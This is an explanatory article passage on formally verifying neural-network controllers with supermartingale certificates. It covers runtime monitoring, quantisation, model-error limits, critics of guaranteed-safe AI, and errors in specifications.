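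Their new certificates are complete for systems with countably infinite states, meaning the states could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in the casino and programs with whole-number counters. Every such system that meets its requirement with probability 1 has a certificate, and if the probability is lower, there are certificates that prove bounds as close to it as desired. The cart isn't covered, because its position and speed vary continuously. For continuous systems, the paper shows that a proof can always be broken into simpler problems about reaching and avoiding regions, but it doesn't provide complete certificates for all of those problems.

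*Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that relaxing the rule against negative values made searches for certificates among formulas of a fixed shape succeed substantially more often.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already uses a function that resembles a certificate. The *value function* of a policy, *V*(*s*), is the expected total reward from following the policy from state *s*, with a reward *t* steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Many algorithms estimate *V* during training. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), which Giacobbe co-wrote, proves that under a suitable reward, a constant minus *V* is a Streett supermartingale.

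The idea is easiest to see when the policy has to reach a region and stay there. Give a reward of 1 for each step inside the region and 0 for each step outside. A policy that never leaves the region collects

*C* = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the highest possible value. Outside the region there is no immediate reward, so *V*(*s*) = γ · E[*V*(next state)]. Dividing by γ shows that *V* rises on average at every step before arrival, because the same future reward is now one step closer. So *W* = *C* − *V* is never negative, falls on average until the system arrives, and then stays at zero.

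However, a Streett supermartingale has to fall by at least some fixed ε, and the fall could become arbitrarily small at states far from the region. The theorem therefore assumes that the expected time to reach the region is at most some number *H*, which in this simple case makes the fall at least γᴴ⁻¹. The theorem also assumes that the starting states lie in a set that the system never leaves, and that the policy reaches the region with probability 1 from every state in that set.

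For other requirements, the reward goes to states in *B* and to states from which the system will never visit *A* or *B* again. Identifying the second kind is often unrealistic because it depends on everything the policy will do later. Abate, Contro and colleagues therefore offer another reward that depends only on the specification: positive in *B*, negative at states in *A* but not *B*, and zero elsewhere. Discounting applies only on steps with a nonzero reward. This version requires a limit on the expected number of visits to *A* before the system reaches *B*, and the positive reward must be large enough compared with the penalty. The paper leaves open how well standard learning algorithms would work with the unusual discounting.

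These assumptions guarantee in advance that the value function will work, but nobody has to prove them if a solver can directly check the finished certificate and the set that the system never leaves.

The paper illustrates the theorems with the system

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.5·*x*(*t*) + *w*(*t*), starting from *x* = 100,

where the noise *w* is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The requirement is that *x* never drops below −1 before settling between −1 and 1 for good. Without noise, *x* would go 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.125, 1.5625, 0.78. The noise can never add up to more than 0.2, because each step halves what has accumulated, so *x* always enters the region at step 7. From there the next value is at most 0.6 from zero, so *x* never leaves.

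With γ = 0.99, *C* is 100 and the value at the start is 100 × 0.99⁷, or about 93.2. The certificate *W* therefore starts at 6.8 and falls to 5.9, 4.9, 3.9, 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0, so it is always close to the number of steps left. Its smallest fall is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, which bounds the expected arrival time at 7.2 steps. The 2024 paper certified the same system with the function *x* + 1, which starts at 101 and has a guaranteed fall of 0.5. This proof that *x* settles is equally valid, but it bounds the time at 202 steps.

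Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, holes and labelled zones. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. They wrote eight specifications, including "reach *b* and always avoid *h*", and picked two policies for each, one that satisfied the specification with probability 1 and one that did not. Because they knew all the transition probabilities, they calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. They then checked the certificate conditions at every state the policy could reach.

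All eight satisfying policies produced valid certificates, and all eight failing policies produced invalid ones. PRISM, an established program for calculating the probability that a finite system meets its specification, independently gave 1 for every satisfying policy and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the failing ones. The result confirms that the theorems and the code agree, but it doesn't show a practical advantage, since PRISM can already check systems of this size without a certificate.

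The advantage would come in large or continuous systems, where PRISM can't enumerate the states and a neural network would have to approximate *V* from sampled runs. Abate, Contro and colleagues leave this to future work, and point out that a check could then fail because of approximation errors, even if the policy satisfies its specification. If a task takes up to 1,000 steps, which is 20 seconds for the cart, the fall that the theorem guarantees is at most about 0.04% of the range of *W*, even with the best choice of γ. Errors of that size between neighbouring states could invalidate a correct policy's certificate.

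## What limits the guarantee: scale and the accuracy of the system model

The policies proved safe in the previous section controlled systems with at most six variables, and every proof assumed the system model was correct. Power grids and aircraft have far more variables, and engineers know their equations less exactly. These two problems also make each other worse, because the solver has more to check when a proof allows for uncertainty in the model.

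### The cost of checking every state

The project's biggest challenge, according to the Manifund description, is the curse of dimensionality, which means that the size of a space grows exponentially with its number of variables. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. A computer checking a billion cells per second would need more than 3,000 years for the larger grid.

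Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain how fine such a grid has to be. If *L* limits how steeply the certificate and the system can change, and the check needs a precision of *c*, the grid points must be about *c*/*L* apart. A region one unit wide in each of *d* dimensions therefore needs about (*L*/*c*)ᵈ points. Doubling *L* quadruples the number of points in two dimensions and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten.

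Solvers that reason about formulas can avoid the grid, but the size of the network then becomes a problem. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It has two modes, so a network with *H* of these neurons has up to 2ᴴ combinations of modes, each with its own linear formula. Most combinations usually never occur. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) describes a trained network with 28 neurons and thus 268 million possible combinations, of which only 12 occurred in the region studied. There is no guarantee that so few would occur in a larger network.

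Nonlinear dynamics make verification harder still, because the solver must handle the network together with equations that may contain products, sines or exponentials. No algorithm can answer every safety question about systems that move continuously. Abate and colleagues noted that the largest nonlinear model in the annual competition for tools of this kind had seven variables.

Verifiers can handle much larger neural networks when there is no physical system to consider. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) lists benchmarks from an international competition for verifiers. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, while the two benchmarks for neural certificates have 275 parameters and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Verifying a classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one image can alter its answer, so the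 verifier only has to cover inputs close to that image. A certificate has to hold throughout a region, with the controller's output feeding back into the system. The classifier benchmark is therefore no evidence that a controller of that size can be certified.

Some of the computation time comes from the choice of solver. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces general-purpose solvers with a method that approximates the system's equations by linear ones in small regions, with a proven limit on the error. It then applies fast techniques for bounding a network's output. The method subdivides regions only where the bounds are too loose, and computers can check the pieces in parallel. This makes larger networks practical, but adding computers can't by itself offset the exponential growth in computation.

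Abate argues that certificates avoid one cause of the explosion because they don't require a finite copy of the system with a separate state for each cell. This helps with storage and search, but the solver still has to rule out a violation at every state.

### Checking only where the system goes

A single run visits a very small part of the state space, so Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, working without Giacobbe, check certificates while the system operates. At 100 grid points per unit of length, checking a path one unit long takes about 100 points, compared with 10²⁰ for a ten-dimensional unit cube.

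Nobody knows the path in advance, so their monitor works a short distance ahead of the system:

1. It observes the current state and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time.
2. A verifier checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region.
3. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning, and a backup can take over before the system reaches the unverified area.

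The monitor must finish each check quickly and look far enough ahead to leave time to act. Suppose a vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every tenth of a second. Each check must finish within a tenth of a second and cover the next 2.2 seconds, because one interval passes during the check and another before the next result arrives. The team demonstrated the approach on a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

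This makes checking take much less computation, but it gives up the guarantee that a full proof offers before deployment, which covers every permitted starting state for unlimited time. The monitor establishes only that the certificate is valid for the next few seconds of the current run, and an operator can't know beforehand how often it will interrupt the system. Some warnings will be unnecessary, because the predicted region includes states the system would never have reached. The operator also needs a backup that works from whatever state the system is in when a warning comes, which is easier to provide for a car that can brake than for an aircraft in flight.

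### When the system model is wrong

The earlier example, *x*(*t*+1) = *k*·*x*(*t*) with *k* = −0.5, used |*x*|, the distance from zero, as its certificate. If the real system has *k* = −1.1, the proof is still correct for *k* = −0.5 but doesn't apply to the real system. There the distance grows by 10% per step instead of halving, and after 25 steps it is almost eleven times as large as at the start.

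The same certificate can cover many systems. Since |*kx*| = |*k*|·|*x*|, the distance falls for every *k* strictly between −1 and 1. An engineer who measures *k* as −0.5, with an error of at most 0.2, can therefore rely on the proof without knowing *k* exactly.

Some valid certificates tolerate less error in the model. The earlier two-weight network, with slope *a* to the right of zero and *b* to the left, is valid at *k* = −0.5 when *a*/*b* is between 1/2 and 2, so a ratio of 1.9 passes. At *k* = −0.6, the ratio has to be below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so that certificate fails even though the system still converges. To avoid this, the engineer can have the solver search for violations at any *x* and any *k* between, say, −0.9 and 0.9. The counterexamples then push the learner towards ratios between 0.9 and 1.11, which work for the whole range.

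The drawback is that *k* becomes another unknown for the solver, so a machine with ten variables and five uncertain parameters is a fifteen-dimensional problem.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, apply this idea to random systems by treating the unknown parameters as part of the state. In their running example, a point starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. At each step it moves by

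*a* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ · (random number between −0.75 and 0.25),

where the controller chooses *a* between 0 and 0.6, and the parameters *u*₁ and *u*₂ lie between −1 and 1. If *u*₁ is 0.5, choosing *a* = 0.6 makes every step go up. If *u*₁ is −1, the point drifts down on average whatever the controller does. No proof can cover the whole range, so their program divides it into values for which the requirement is achievable, values for which it is not, and a remainder it can't decide.

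The paper's controller is a formula that may contain *u*₁ and *u*₂. If it does, an engineer who knows only the range of these parameters can't use it without first measuring their values. The experiments are also small, covering several random walks of this kind. Giacobbe is not an author of the paper, but its method applies to the certificates he helped develop.

### Approximations with a proven error

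Sometimes the equations are known but too complicated to verify directly. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe proposed replacing them with a simpler neural network, called a *neural abstraction*, and adding enough uncertainty to cover the difference.

Let the original system move at a rate of *f(x)* plus a disturbance of size at most δ. A network *N* learns to imitate *f* in a learner-verifier loop, which ends when the solver proves that

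‖*f(x)* − *N(x)*‖ ≤ ε − δ

at every state in the region. The true rate of movement can then differ from *N(x)* by at most (ε − δ) for the approximation plus δ for the disturbance, which makes ε. A model that moves at *N(x)* plus any disturbance up to ε therefore includes every possible run of the original. If the new model is safe, so is the original. The reverse doesn't hold, because the extra disturbance may produce unsafe runs that the original system never has.

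Abate and colleagues tested their neural method on six models and proved all six safe over one to two units of time. Flow*, an established tool, succeeded on two. It was faster on both, taking 1.3 seconds instead of 215 on a jet engine model and 62 seconds instead of 219 on a steam governor. The neural method did better on awkward equations, including some whose derivatives become infinite. Checking the error bound took the most time, and the researchers list scaling to more variables as an open problem.

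The bound covers only the difference between the network and the equations. In principle, δ could also cover the difference between the equations and a physical jet engine, but someone would have to estimate that from measurements, since a solver can only examine formulas. The method puts the uncertainty about the physical world into one explicit number, so the proof is only as reliable as that estimate.

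### Testing the certificate after deployment

Monitoring can test such assumptions. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for random systems that checks whether the certificate's value actually falls on average. This monitor addresses errors in the model, whereas the satellite monitor addresses the amount of computation that verification requires.

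A supermartingale certificate can rise by chance, so a single rise doesn't show that it is invalid. The monitor therefore simulates a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, bets that the certificate's next value will be higher than the guarantee allows on average. If the certificate is valid, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth never rises on average. By the argument used earlier for safety, the wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs.

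In their example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards a target with probability 3/4 at each step and slips back 0.01 units with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 units per step on average, as the certificate guarantees. The bet scores 3/4 for a slip and −1/4 for a forward step, so its average score is zero at this slip rate. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot then reaches a slope where it slips half the time, the monitor's wealth typically grows by a factor of about 1.2 every two steps and passes 100 after about 50 steps.

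A theorem limits false alarms, but no equivalent theorem shows that the monitor will notice a real problem in time. The evidence that it will comes from experiments in which Giacobbe and colleagues changed the system's behaviour after certification. While a robot is on flat ground, the monitor gets no information about a slope the robot hasn't reached, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the certificate is valid everywhere. An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean danger. If the slope raised the chance of a slip only to 30%, the robot would still make progress on average, but more slowly than the certificate guarantees.

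### From real numbers to chips

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but small devices often round numbers to eight bits or fewer to save power and time. This rounding, called *quantisation*, produces a slightly different network. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a proof about the original network may not hold for the rounded one.

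More bits don't always make a network safer. Rounded to the nearest value, with ties rounded up, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A controller that brakes whenever a signal exceeds 0.3 would therefore brake with one digit, fail to brake with two, and brake again with three. The paper constructs a small network in which whether a safety property holds also switches back and forth as precision increases, so verifying one version doesn't show that a more or less precise version is safe.

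Their solution was to give the solver the exact integer operations that the chip performs. They tested it on an 890-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, looking for tiny changes to an image that would make the network misread the digit. The solver found every such change within 16 hours, with a median time of 3 hours and 41 minutes. A more direct translation of the same problem timed out on every case above six bits. Modelling the hardware accurately therefore makes verification harder to scale.

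Rounding can also make the original requirement impossible for a controller to meet. Suppose a sensor rounds the angle of the pole to the nearest degree. When the pole leans by 0.4 degrees, the sensor reads zero and the controller does nothing, so the pole tips further until the reading changes. The pole may stay up but never settle exactly upright. Manino, who is also on the Zeroth Research team, calls the range of angles where the controller does nothing a "dead zone". If the system doesn't converge to the target, no Lyapunov function can fall at every state except the target. Manino therefore requires the function to fall only outside a small region around the target, which proves that the system gets close to it.

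Manino is developing this approach with the University of Birmingham and ARIA, which also funds Giacobbe's project on hardware-level verification. Even a proof that accounts for every bit assumes that the chip works as designed, so it doesn't cover failures such as a broken transistor or an overheated circuit.

### The critics and their replies

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against guarantees for AI in his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that scientists have no models of the physical and social world accurate enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about real events.

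One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

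Other threats are much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, down to its wiring.

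In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies, and that the proposals concerned narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesiser being unable to produce certain listed pathogens. Martinez Suñe added that the requirement can involve probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on proving a failure rate of zero.

Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model doesn't have to be exact. If it includes only a correct upper limit on a temperature, such as 50 degrees, a proof can use that limit without the exact temperature. Ammann also recommends monitors, backup controllers and guarantees that cover only a short period, after which the system must pass another check or shut down. Her example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers represented the soft rubber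 on the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The example shows that a simple model can be good enough for a robot to perform well, which is a lower standard than proof.

The disagreement is about whether a model can be broad enough to include the real system and still narrow enough to prove something useful. A model in which anything can happen is always correct, but no controller is safe in it. One comment on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and another asks how anyone could produce one for human psychology. Ammann's reply gives no worked example of such a model and relies partly on future AI systems to help build better ones.

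Monitoring is useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the system model being right and a monitor can reveal when it isn't. The first comment supports monitoring but is wrong that it would be pointless for such a person.

How much this criticism matters for Giacobbe's narrower aims depends on the application. It matters least for a robot arm or the cart, whose equations engineers can test part by part. It matters more for a power grid, where demand depends on the weather and millions of people, and more still for a supply chain, where suppliers can go bankrupt or change their minds. His methods can represent uncertain demand as a disturbance or a random variable, but somebody has to justify the limits on the disturbance or the probabilities of the variable, and past data may be a poor guide to a crisis.

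Dickson's question about matching the proof to the machine applies even to the robot arm, since its parts wear out and technicians replace them. Ammann lists a version of this problem among the open challenges for ARIA's programme. Dickson does expect formal verification to make cars and drones safer through proofs about approximate models that run on board. In practice, this is close to what Giacobbe proposes for controllers, though Dickson would not call the result a guarantee about the physical world.

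### Errors in the specification

Even with a perfect system model, a certificate doesn't guarantee the intended behavior if the specification is wrong. Suppose an engineer means to require that the pole never leans more than 12 degrees, but the software treats the number as 12 radians, almost two full turns. A pole lying flat on the cart leans by about 1.6 radians, so it satisfies the requirement. The solver would correctly accept a certificate for a controller that lets the pole fall.

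Omitted requirements are harder to spot than wrong units. A warehouse robot that must never hit anyone can meet that requirement by never moving. If the engineer adds that it must deliver every parcel, it may still block a fire exit on the way. A monitor that compares the robot with its model and certificate will not detect this, because the robot is behaving exactly as proved.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that approaches based on specifying correct behaviour face fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case. Searching for errors in simple ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet solvers often succeed, so this alone is not a decisive objection to Giacobbe's method. Writing down what people want is a more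 serious difficulty, because faster solvers don't make it easier.

Ammann accepts in the programme thesis that as AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. As a simple precaution, engineers can test the specification on controllers that should fail. If the solver accepts a cart whose motor is switched off, the specification or the model contains an error.
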